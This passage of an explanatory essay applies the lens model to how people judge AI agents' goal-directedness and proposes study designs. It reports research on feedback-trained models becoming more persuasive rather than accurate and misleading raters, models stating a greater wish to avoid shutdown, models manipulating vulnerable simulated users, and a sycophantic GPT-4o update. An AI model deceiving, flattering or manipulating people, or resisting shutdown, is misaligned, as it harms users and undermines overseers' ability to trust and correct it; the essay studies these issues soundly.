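- The model reasoned before giving its answer instead of afterwards, and the reward model received new instructions.

Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to 50 percent. Some of the improvement during training probably came from learning to answer in the required format, since early responses sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer. But guessing would give about 50 percent, so most of the final gain must come from better answers.

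They then went back to the shortened stories but kept the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that the improvement required the full story. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be its only cause, although Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that the pattern was "entirely due" to it. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the researchers didn't test those two changes separately.

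Whether accuracy falls slightly or stays flat may not matter much to a rater, because in either case a model could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether this happened in the repaired experiment.

Better answers would not guarantee better judgments either. If 72 percent of a system's answers are correct, someone who approves every answer is wrong only 28 percent of the time, less often than the raters in the original study. But that person isn't telling right answers from wrong ones, and the correlation between their judgments and correctness is undefined because the judgments never vary. A repeat of the human study should report approval, correctness and achievement together.

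The programming experiment has milder problems. Between 30 and 35 percent of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and were cut off at the end. The model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the experiment. The programming experiment is now the better evidence of the two, although it had only ten raters.

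### The authors' reply

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original authors say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is weak. They add that real people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer either. They say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also point out that they never prompted or directly rewarded the model to deceive people. They regard intention as a matter of degree and stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

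The critics respond to part of this. The earlier experiments that inspired the task-specific reward also withheld the story from human judges, but they gave the judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, while the reward model had no comparable help.

The reply seems right that a flawed reward can produce deception without anyone intending it. It seems less convincing about realism, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid training on questions the system couldn't answer. The original paper also called its pipeline standard without describing these limits.

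In lens terms, a system that couldn't improve the criterion could improve only the cues. Under gentle training, correctness rises only if it covaries with the reward among the answers the system can give to the same question. Most of the shortened stories gave the system no basis for a correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have reliably recognized one. Persuasiveness still varied among the answers, so training could increase it.

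The two experiments therefore represent different conditions that real systems may face. An agent fixing a program usually has the information it needs, as the model did in the repaired experiment. When the agent works on something its raters can't check, such as a large program they have no time to read, its situation is closer to the model's in the original experiment. Whether training damages a cue probably depends on the task as well as the system.

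The raters judged roughly the same property that training had rewarded, since a rater approves an answer by calling it correct. Judging goal-directedness is a different task, so the effect there could be smaller than on judgments of correctness, or could go in the opposite direction.

### Human-like language and stated goals

Length is one cue that training for approval can clearly increase. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Singhal and others in which a model wrote longer answers of lower quality after training on a reward learned from users' votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. This fits the prediction from the PRISM ratings, where length had the largest weight.

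Training can also change what a model writes about its own wishes. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate large sets of questions on topics including political views and attitudes to being switched off. Models with more feedback training expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown. The models are now old, and the questions measured statements rather than behaviour. The result is relevant to a lens model study because it shows that training can make a stated preference more common even if nobody meant to encourage it.

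Other evidence points to less human-like language. In *HumT DumT*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how human-like a text's tone is, using the relative probabilities that a language model assigns to the text. They found that users preferred less human-like answers in many contexts, based on datasets of preferences and everyday use. If a reward model learned the same preference, training would make the tone less human-like. The covariance formula predicts this only when other rewarded features, such as length, don't have the opposite effect.

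These results needn't conflict, because a model can adopt a more impersonal tone and still express a preference when a question asks for one. Researchers who combined both cues into a single human-likeness score could see no change in it even if one cue had become more common and the other less common.

Such cues can come from design as well as from raters' approval. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, describe human-like features as something that designers build in and adjust, though some may get in inadvertently. They divide the cues into appearance, language (such as first-person pronouns), behaviour (such as pursuing a goal without a prompt) and signs of reasoning (such as correcting oneself). A study of released systems would measure the combined effect of these design choices and feedback training.

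Xiao and colleagues treat the overall strength of these cues as a single parameter, which designers can raise or lower to match the system's abilities. Their proposal is conceptual and doesn't include measurements of trained models. If designers followed it, human-like cues would become a better sign of competence, but not necessarily of goal-directedness. Adjusting all the cues together would also make them more correlated across systems, which usually raises G even if raters have learned nothing.

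### Training on users' own feedback

Developers can also train on reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down after an answer. Unlike paid raters, users have a personal interest in the conversation, and some are easier to manipulate than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings. The critique of the reading experiment, which Carroll later advised, makes the same distinction between users and paid raters.

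The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaining positive feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Williams and Carroll also tried remedies such as further safety training and filtering out bad outputs with another language model. These helped in some settings but made the behaviour subtler in others.

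Simulated users can't show how often the same tactics would work on people, but a released product provides some evidence. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. In its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the changes that probably contributed.

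Because of targeting, people judging agency from a random sample of transcripts may see little or no manipulation. A sample of 100 would include an average of two transcripts involving vulnerable users, with a 13 percent chance of including none. If raters scored the manipulative transcripts two points higher on the 10-point scale, the overall average would rise by only 0.04. A study could easily miss that change even if its raters recognized all the manipulation they saw.

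The best evidence of a goal here may be the difference between how the system treats vulnerable users and how it treats others, which suggests that its behaviour is organized towards approval. In a single transcript, a manipulative answer could be a blunder, and an appropriate one looks harmless. Raters who score one transcript at a time never see the difference in treatment, so researchers would have to show them several conversations with the same system and ask for one judgment of the whole set.

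The effect of flattery on judged agency is less clear. One user may think a system that agrees with everything has no aims of its own, while another may think it badly wants to please. They could then give the same cue weights of opposite sign, and an average near zero would hide two strong, conflicting interpretations.

### People who control their own cues

Liars try to look honest because they know that others will judge them, so human judgments help shape the cues they produce, as they do for trained systems. People are poor at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined many experiments and found that people judged 54 percent of statements correctly on average, recognizing 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths. If half the statements are lies, those figures correspond to a correlation of only 0.08 between lying and being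 judged a liar.

There are two obvious explanations. People may rely on the wrong cues, or lying may leave few useful ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both with the lens model in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, a set of four meta-analyses. The first covered 66 cues in 153 samples and measured how strongly each cue correlated with judgments of deception. People were much more likely to judge speakers as liars if they seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15, although people often say they rely on it. As with Hammond's clinicians, the weight people say they give a cue differs from the weight they actually give it.

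People mostly used the right cues. Across cues, the strength of a cue's association with judged deception correlated with the strength of its association with actual deception at 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. In the final analysis, predictions of actual lying matched predictions of judged lying very closely, which corresponds to a high G in the equation. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak.

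This matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_e is 0.25, G is 0.95, R_s is 0.70 and C is zero. Achievement is then 0.166. Teaching people the ideal weights would raise it only to 0.175, but finding situations in which the cues were twice as informative (R_e = 0.50) would raise it to about 0.33. Hartwig and Bond similarly recommend increasing the behavioural differences between liars and truth-tellers over teaching people which cues are valid. The equivalent for the repair agent would be to give it tasks on which goal-directed and aimless systems behave very differently.

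Some cues may be poorly measured even when matching is high. Incompetence and ambivalence are impressions that observers form, and an observer who already suspects a lie may see more of both. The same could happen if a study of agents used "seems determined" as a cue. Counts of new attempts or changes of method are less likely to depend on the judgment they are supposed to predict.

Human deception is an imperfect analogy for feedback training. A liar knows the truth and changes their behaviour to hide it from a particular listener. Feedback training can add plans to a system's transcripts without any intention to mislead, and the many ratings used in training affect conversations with people who never gave one. Training can also change the criterion by making the system more goal-directed, whereas practice at seeming honest doesn't change whether a statement is true.

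The criterion is also much clearer for lies. In a typical experiment, researchers know which statements are false because they told some participants to lie, but for most released agents they have only an estimate of goal-directedness.

Hartwig and Bond's finding that people's judgments mostly rely on the right cues to lying may be the least likely to carry over to AI. People have a lifetime of experience with other people's lies, and the signs of lying probably change slowly. The signs of goal-directedness in AI may change with every round of training, and few users learn afterwards whether their judgments were right. Raters of AI may therefore have both weak cues and outdated weights, while Hartwig and Bond found mainly weak cues in lie detection.

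## Separating changes in the system from changes in the raters

Outdated weights would do little harm if raters corrected them quickly. But if raters do adjust, G, R_s and the average rating can change both because training altered the system and because the raters gained experience. A study has to separate these effects, which a simple comparison before and after training can't do.

### What helps people learn new weights

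Lens model experiments on learning usually give judges several blocks of practice and compare the first with the last. Karelaia and Hogarth found that G·R_s, the part of accuracy that doesn't depend on how predictable the environment is, rose by 0.20 on average, from 0.51. Achievement rose by 0.18, from 0.41. The judges had an average of 103 practice trials.

Judges received different information in different experiments. Outcome feedback gives them the right answer after each case. Cognitive feedback shows them how they weighted the cues, and task information describes how the cues relate to the criterion.

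| Feedback during practice | G·R_s at the start | Gain in G·R_s | r_a at the start | Gain in r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Judges who received task information gained most, but they also started lowest, so they had the most room to improve. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for starting level and features of the task, task information still added about 0.1 to the gain in G·R_s but had no significant effect on the gain in achievement. Outcome and cognitive feedback had no detectable benefit on either measure. The large gain without feedback comes from only ten environments and may partly reflect judges becoming more consistent with practice.

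People who use AI agents rarely get any of this feedback, because a program's success or failure doesn't show how hard the agent tried. Experience alone could therefore make raters more consistent, or shift their ratings up or down, without bringing the weights they give to cues closer to the right ones.

Researchers could supply the missing task information by measuring the ecological validities for a new system and telling raters the results. In case A of the worked example, where plans had lost most of their validity, ideal weights would raise achievement from 0.338 to 0.464 if R_s stayed the same. But the advice would be out of date after the next round of training, and researchers would have to measure the validities again.

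How much practice helps may also depend on how correlated the cues are. In environments with highly correlated cues, G·R_s averaged 0.83 where judges could practise and 0.46 where they couldn't. With uncorrelated cues, the averages were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72. The comparison for highly correlated cues includes only 25 environments. If this pattern holds for transcripts, training that removes the correlation between plans and attempts could make new weights harder to learn just when raters need them.

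### Evidence that raters change

Even brief contact with a chatbot can change how much mind people see in it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, studied the effects of exposure and of differences between people. QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a copy of a Psychology Today column by one of the researchers, summarizes the four experiments. Participants rated chatbots' agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Some read sample responses, and others talked to a chatbot. Agency ratings tended to rise after exposure, and experience ratings sometimes did too.

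Reading samples sometimes had a larger effect than talking to the chatbot. The column suggests that people who chose their own questions asked plain factual ones, while the samples displayed humour and creativity. Researchers studying "exposure" therefore have to specify what people will see. An earlier experiment described by Ladak and colleagues found a similar rise in both ratings after people saw just three short prompts with ChatGPT's replies.

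A higher rating after exposure isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who knew little about chatbots may have learned something true about what chatbots can do. These experiments had no criterion for agency, so they can show that the average rating changed but not whether mean bias grew or shrank. They also don't show whether people changed the weight they give to particular cues.

Exposure may also change the standard people judge by. Pazhoohi asked people to rate their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human these capacities are, before and after they saw responses from language models. Afterwards, they rated themselves higher on both capacities and considered both less uniquely human. If the scale's reference point moves in this way, a rating of 7 may not mean the same thing before and after exposure.

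Survey results are consistent with the experiments but harder to interpret. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reviews research in which people who knew AI systems better attributed more consciousness to language models. Familiarity could cause this, but people who readily see minds in machines may also spend more time talking to them.

The most detailed evidence on how raters change over time comes from judgments of research ideas rather than of goal-directedness. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, each participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. Participants scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight narrower qualities, such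 as originality and clarity.

Scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. This result is compatible with no drift, although the paper's title says that judgment drifts. The evidence for noise is much stronger. The two scores for the same idea had an intraclass correlation of only 0.59 (1 would mean identical scores), and an individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call the change more than noise.

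The weights seemed more stable. Zhang and colleagues regressed overall quality on the eight narrower ratings and found no significant change in any weight between waves. But the predictors were the participants' own impressions, not features of the text. A participant could start to find long proposals less clear while giving clarity the same weight as before, and the regression weights would not reveal that shift. The researchers also standardized the ratings separately in each wave, which can hide changes in the spread of the ratings.

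Between waves, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of scores and used it to choose new ideas from the same pool. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher. After they subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gain was transient. But the interval includes the original gain of 0.29, so the data can't show whether the new ideas were better. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from having only one repeated idea per person. Detecting a drift of 0.44 points with 80 percent power would take about 200 people with one repeated idea each, or about 40 people with five, if everyone drifts by the same amount.

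### When raters and system keep adjusting

Feedback training can run for many rounds. If raters change how they weight cues after each round and developers retrain the system on the new ratings, a before-and-after comparison captures only one step of the process.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed such processes in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the data it is about. In their basic procedure, someone finds the best rule for the current data, uses it, collects the resulting data, and fits the rule again. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that its use produces.

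They prove that repeated refitting converges on a single stable rule if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the rule. Strong convexity means that the error curves upwards enough around the best rule to make that rule clearly better than its neighbours. Smoothness limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the rule or the data change, with larger values allowing more abrupt changes. So refitting settles when changing the rule has little effect on the data and changing the data has little effect on the best rule. When the condition fails, refitting may never settle.

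Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming gives a simple example. Let w be the weight raters give to plans, and let the pressure on the system to add plans be s·w, where s measures how strongly training responds to the raters. The natural amount of planning and the system's readiness to add plans are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The best weight for the next round is then

w_next = 1 / (1 + s²w²)

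With s = 1 and a starting weight of 1, the weights in successive rounds are 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and they settle at 0.68. With s = 3, the weights end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. When raters rely heavily on plans, the system adds many empty ones to the transcripts. The raters then give plans little weight, and the system stops adding them. The correlation between written plans and natural planning alternates between 0.36 and 0.93, so a researcher who sampled only one round would report either that training had ruined the cue or that the cue was excellent, depending on the round.

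The process settles in this example if s is below 2, a threshold that comes from the slope of the update formula. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because squared error isn't smooth in the required sense when the cue has no upper limit. Slower adjustment also helps. If the raters moved only halfway to the new best weight each time, they would settle at about 0.40 even with s = 3.

As in Frankel and Kartik's own example, settling at 0.68 would still be less accurate than committing to a lower weight.

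The example assumes that raters learn the best weight after every round and that the system is trained on their judgments of planning. Approval raters usually meet neither condition. They may tire of plans or grow to expect them, but they have no measurements of how informative plans are. Wide swings therefore seem most likely where a developer uses agency judgments as a training signal and regularly refits them to a criterion. Elsewhere, the weights may stay out of date. Researchers can find out which is happening by saving the system after several rounds, not just at the beginning and end.

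### A study that separates the causes

No one appears to have published a full lens model study of how people judge the agency of AI systems, with a criterion, coded cues and individual judgments. The nearest work covers only the judgment side of the lens. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey that examined which cues in a language model's dialogue make it seem conscious. The model's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking mattered more than its apparent knowledge. The same cue could make the model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others, so an agency study should estimate how much cue weights vary between people.

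For the repair agent, a full study could proceed as follows.

1. The researchers choose a criterion before collecting any ratings and compute it from separate runs. They use the same definition for both versions of the agent and estimate its reliability for each.
2. They save the agent just before and just after feedback training, and give both versions the same random sample of repair tasks.
3. Coders record attempts, plans and other cues in every transcript. They don't know which version wrote it, how raters scored it or what its criterion value is.
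4. All raters score the same small set of old transcripts as a baseline. A random half then use the new version for two weeks, and the other half use the old one.
5. Each half splits at random again. One group scores old transcripts and the other scores new ones, with no labels to tell them apart.
6. Every rater scores some transcripts twice, with many others in between.
7. The researchers fit the two regressions in each of the four groups, measuring the cues on the same scale throughout.

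The people who use the old version for two weeks are as practised as the others, but they haven't seen the new system. They have to be different people from those who score the new system's transcripts in the other groups, because scoring those transcripts is itself exposure to the new system. If the same people scored both sets, they would have to score the old transcripts first, and any effect of the new system would be mixed up with the effects of fatigue and practice.

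People with no chatbot experience are now hard to find. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues compared 220 people with and without a short chatbot conversation in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of such systems. Today a study can more realistically control exposure to a particular new system. That also fits the question better, since raters have to cope with changes from one version to the next.

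Blind coding matters because a coder who expects the new version to write empty plans may count its plans more strictly. The coders should also check their reliability separately on old and new transcripts. If new plans are harder to recognize, coding errors would weaken the estimated link between plans and the criterion, and plans would seem to have become less informative.

### What the four groups would show

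The table uses the old transcripts from the worked example and the new ones from case A, except that plans are also 1.5 standard deviations more common in the new ones. Using the new version has led the exposed raters to lower their raw weight for plans from 0.5 to 0.2 and to add 0.2 units to every rating. Their weight for attempts is still 0.4 and their noise variance 0.30. Average goal-directedness is the same in both versions. All the numbers are invented.

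| Transcripts | Raters | Average rating | R_e | G | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Unexposed | 0 | 0.687 | 0.979 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| New | Unexposed | 0.75 | 0.603 | 0.730 | 0.769 | 0.338 |
| Old | Exposed | 0.20 | 0.687 | 0.993 | 0.673 | 0.459 |
| New | Exposed | 0.50 | 0.603 | 0.941 | 0.641 | 0.364 |

Between the first and last rows, the plans lost most of their validity and the raters learned to discount them. R_s fell a lot because raters now respond less to the cues, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of their ratings. An ordinary before-and-after study would have only those two rows. Seeing that G had barely changed while R_s had fallen, a reader would naturally conclude that raters still understood the cues but had become careless, even though their consistency had not declined.

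The middle rows show this. With unexposed raters, the new transcripts lower G by 0.25, which is the effect of the system alone. With old transcripts, exposure raises G slightly but lowers achievement by 0.08, because the exposed raters give plans too little weight. On new transcripts, the same change in weighting raises achievement, though only from 0.338 to 0.364.

The average rating splits in the same way. It rises by 0.75 because of the system and by 0.20 because exposed raters are more generous. These add up to 0.95, but the actual rise is 0.50. The difference of −0.45 is an interaction, since exposed raters give less credit for the extra plans. The researchers have to subtract the change in the average criterion value, which is zero in this example, before calling any of these changes mean bias.

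| What might have changed | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Information in the coded cues (R_e) | Old and new transcripts, using only cues and criterion |
| Effect of the system on G, R_s, C and r_a | Old and new transcripts, both scored by unexposed raters |
| Effect of experience on G, R_s, C and r_a | Exposed and unexposed raters, both scoring old transcripts |
| Raw weights | Exposed and unexposed raters on the same transcripts |
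| Rater noise | Repeated scores from exposed and unexposed raters |
| Generosity towards all transcripts | Change from the baseline set, for raters who score old transcripts again |

Researchers can estimate R_e before they recruit anyone, because it doesn't depend on ratings. If unexposed raters apply the same formula to old and new transcripts, their raw weights should stay the same. If the weights differ, the raters may be giving less credit for each additional plan, or responding to a sign that the researchers didn't code and that occurs with plans in one version but not the other.

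Differences in C need more careful interpretation. If C falls when unexposed raters move from old to new transcripts, an uncoded sign has probably lost its link with goal-directedness. If C is higher for exposed raters than for unexposed raters on the same transcripts, the exposed raters may have discovered a useful sign that the researchers missed. Asking the exposed raters what they noticed would give the coders something new to look for.

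Repeated transcripts also help to find such signs. Half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same transcript estimates that rater's noise variance. In the earlier example with confirmations, the regression left a variance of 0.30 unexplained, but only 0.21 of it was noise. Researchers could see this difference from repeated scores and infer that the rater was responding to something systematic that the regression missed. Raters who remember their first score will appear too consistent, so the repeats shouldn't come soon after the originals.

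### How many judgments

The number of judgments depends on whether the study aims to describe individual raters or the average rater. With two cues, the standard error of one rater's raw weight is

√(σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)))

where σ² is the noise variance, n the number of transcripts and ρ the correlation between the cues. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one rater's weight for plans had dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, a study would need about 58 old transcripts before exposure and 58 after. A drop of 0.1 would take more than 500 each time, which few people would agree to read.

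Groups are more practical. Suppose that raters' true weights for plans have a standard deviation of 0.17, the figure for length in the PRISM data. To detect a difference of 0.1 between the average weights of two groups, with the same 80 percent chance, the study needs:

| Old transcripts per rater | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98 |
| 20 | 72 |
| 40 | 59 |
| 100 | 51 |

Beyond about 40 transcripts, more reading per person saves few raters, because the differences between people remain however precisely the study measures each one.

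The study also needs many transcripts. If 60 people all score the same 40 transcripts, their ratings provide a lot of information about those 40 but much less about the agent. Detecting the fall in R_e from 0.687 to 0.603 would take about 760 transcripts from each version, even with no measurement error in the cues.

A reasonable plan would be 800 transcripts from each version and 60 raters in each of the four groups. Every rater scores 20 baseline transcripts and 40 from the main sample, then scores 10 of those 40 again. Each transcript in the main sample then gets three first-time scores from each group that reads it, and the 600 repeated pairs per group are enough to estimate the average noise variance to within about 6 percent (one standard error). Each rater makes 70 judgments, compared with an average of 88 in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. At five minutes per transcript, the reading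 would take about 1,400 hours in total.

The baseline set is worth the effort. If raters differ in generosity with a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing two groups of 60 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 between their averages, but would often miss the 0.20 difference in the example. Subtracting each rater's own baseline removes most of the differences in generosity. Using twenty baseline transcripts also avoids the weakness of Zhang and colleagues' correction, which depended on a single idea.

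### Episodes, systems or training stages

A correlation over transcripts measures something different from a correlation over systems. In the design above, the cases are episodes, and achievement measures how well raters can tell a more goal-directed repair from a less goal-directed one by the same version of the agent. A buyer choosing between agents needs to know whether people can rank systems, and a developer may want to know whether raters would notice an agent becoming more goal-directed during training.

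If the cases are systems, researchers can average the cues, ratings and criterion over many episodes. Averaging 20 scores for each system would cut the noise variance from 0.30 to 0.015, so R_s would usually be much higher without any improvement in the raters' judgment. But enough systems are hard to find. With eight, the number Everitt and colleagues tested, an observed achievement of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.96. Versions of the same model also resemble each other, so eight systems may provide less information than eight independent cases.

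Training stages are worse in this respect, because many things rise together during training. Suppose plans and goal-directedness both increase steadily for unrelated reasons. They will correlate strongly across stages, even though plans may not predict goal-directedness within any one stage. The correlation between the averages is always 1 or −1 when there are only two stages, unless one of the averages is the same at both.

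Pooling transcripts from different stages mixes the relations within each stage with the differences between stages. Suppose plans have a validity of 0.5 in the old transcripts and 0.1 in the new ones, and become 1.5 standard deviations more common. In an equal mixture of the two sets, their validity is 0.24 if average goal-directedness stays the same, but 0.48 if it rises by one standard deviation, which is nearly as high as before training. Researchers should therefore compute the terms within each stage first and report changes between stages separately.

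Eight hundred transcripts from one agent before and after training are evidence about only one training run. Suppose training lowers achievement by 0.20 on average, but the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single run could plausibly show anything from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.10, however many transcripts the raters read. With nine runs, the standard error of the estimated average effect would be 0.05.

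Brunswik complained about a similar mistake in psychology. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, researchers sampled people carefully but generalized freely from whatever situations they had put them in. Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations from a defined population too. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 judgments from her ordinary surroundings.

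A study of AI agents could do something similar by sampling the tasks users actually give them, or by asking users at random moments how goal-directed the agent seems. Sampling tasks is easier to combine with a criterion, because researchers can rerun the tasks. The raters also need to know which unit they are judging. If they score "this agent" while the criterion describes "this episode", part of the disagreement will come from how the question was worded.

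### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, and the lens model applies to these judges too. A language model can score all 800 transcripts without fatigue affecting its scores. If the cue correlation and noise were the same as in the worked example, each of its raw weights would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is precise enough to study each judge separately.

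*Whose Alignment?* estimated such weights for ten language models deciding human rights cases and compared them with the weights that best predicted the court's own decisions. The data were 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial, coded for 45 features. Agreement between the two sets of weights was measured by their cosine:

cos = β_org·β_LLM / (‖β_org‖·‖β_LLM‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching weights, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The cosine resembles G but leaves out the correlations among the cues. For the worked example before training, the cosine of the criterion's and the rater's weights is 0.962, which is what G would be if the cues were uncorrelated. The two can differ much more for the rater who looked only at plans, whose cosine is 0.580 however the cues correlate, while G reaches 0.965 when the cues nearly always occur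 together. Reporting both would help readers see whether a change in G comes from the weights or from the correlations among the cues.

The models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and those with weights closer to the court's also made more accurate decisions. Telling a model the court's weights, which is a form of task information, improved agreement for eight of the ten. The gain was statistically significant for three models that had started with relatively poor agreement. Showing models how their own weights differed from the court's helped six but made one of the best much worse.

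The same treatment did little for five models deciding consumer credit cases. The models were consistent, in that simple formulas predicted their decisions from the cues very well, but the weights they gave the cues had almost nothing in common with the bank's. Their accuracy was close to guessing. Average judgments also varied, with approval rates ranging from 5.5 to 68 percent and little difference in accuracy. High consistency in a language model judge is therefore no sign that it is using the right cues, and its average judgment needs checking separately.

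In the crossed study, a language model judge could serve as a rater that doesn't learn. If the researchers keep its version and instructions the same, any difference in its G or R_s between old and new transcripts must come from the transcripts, apart from sampling error. Unexposed people are a weaker control because they may read about the new system in the news. The researchers need to store the model or pin its version, because a provider's update could change the rater without anyone noticing.

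A judge that never changes may still be a poor substitute for people. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play users talking to an assistant and measured how much mind each side attributed to the other. Changing the model that played the user changed both the overall level of attribution and the effects of the user's described personality and the assistant's style and memory. In lens model terms, the judges differed in both their averages and their weights.

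Researchers should therefore use several language model judges and compare each one's raw weights with people's weights for the same transcripts. They should also avoid any judge related to the reward model used to train the agent. Training will have pushed the transcripts towards what that model scores highly, and a related judge may well score the same things highly.
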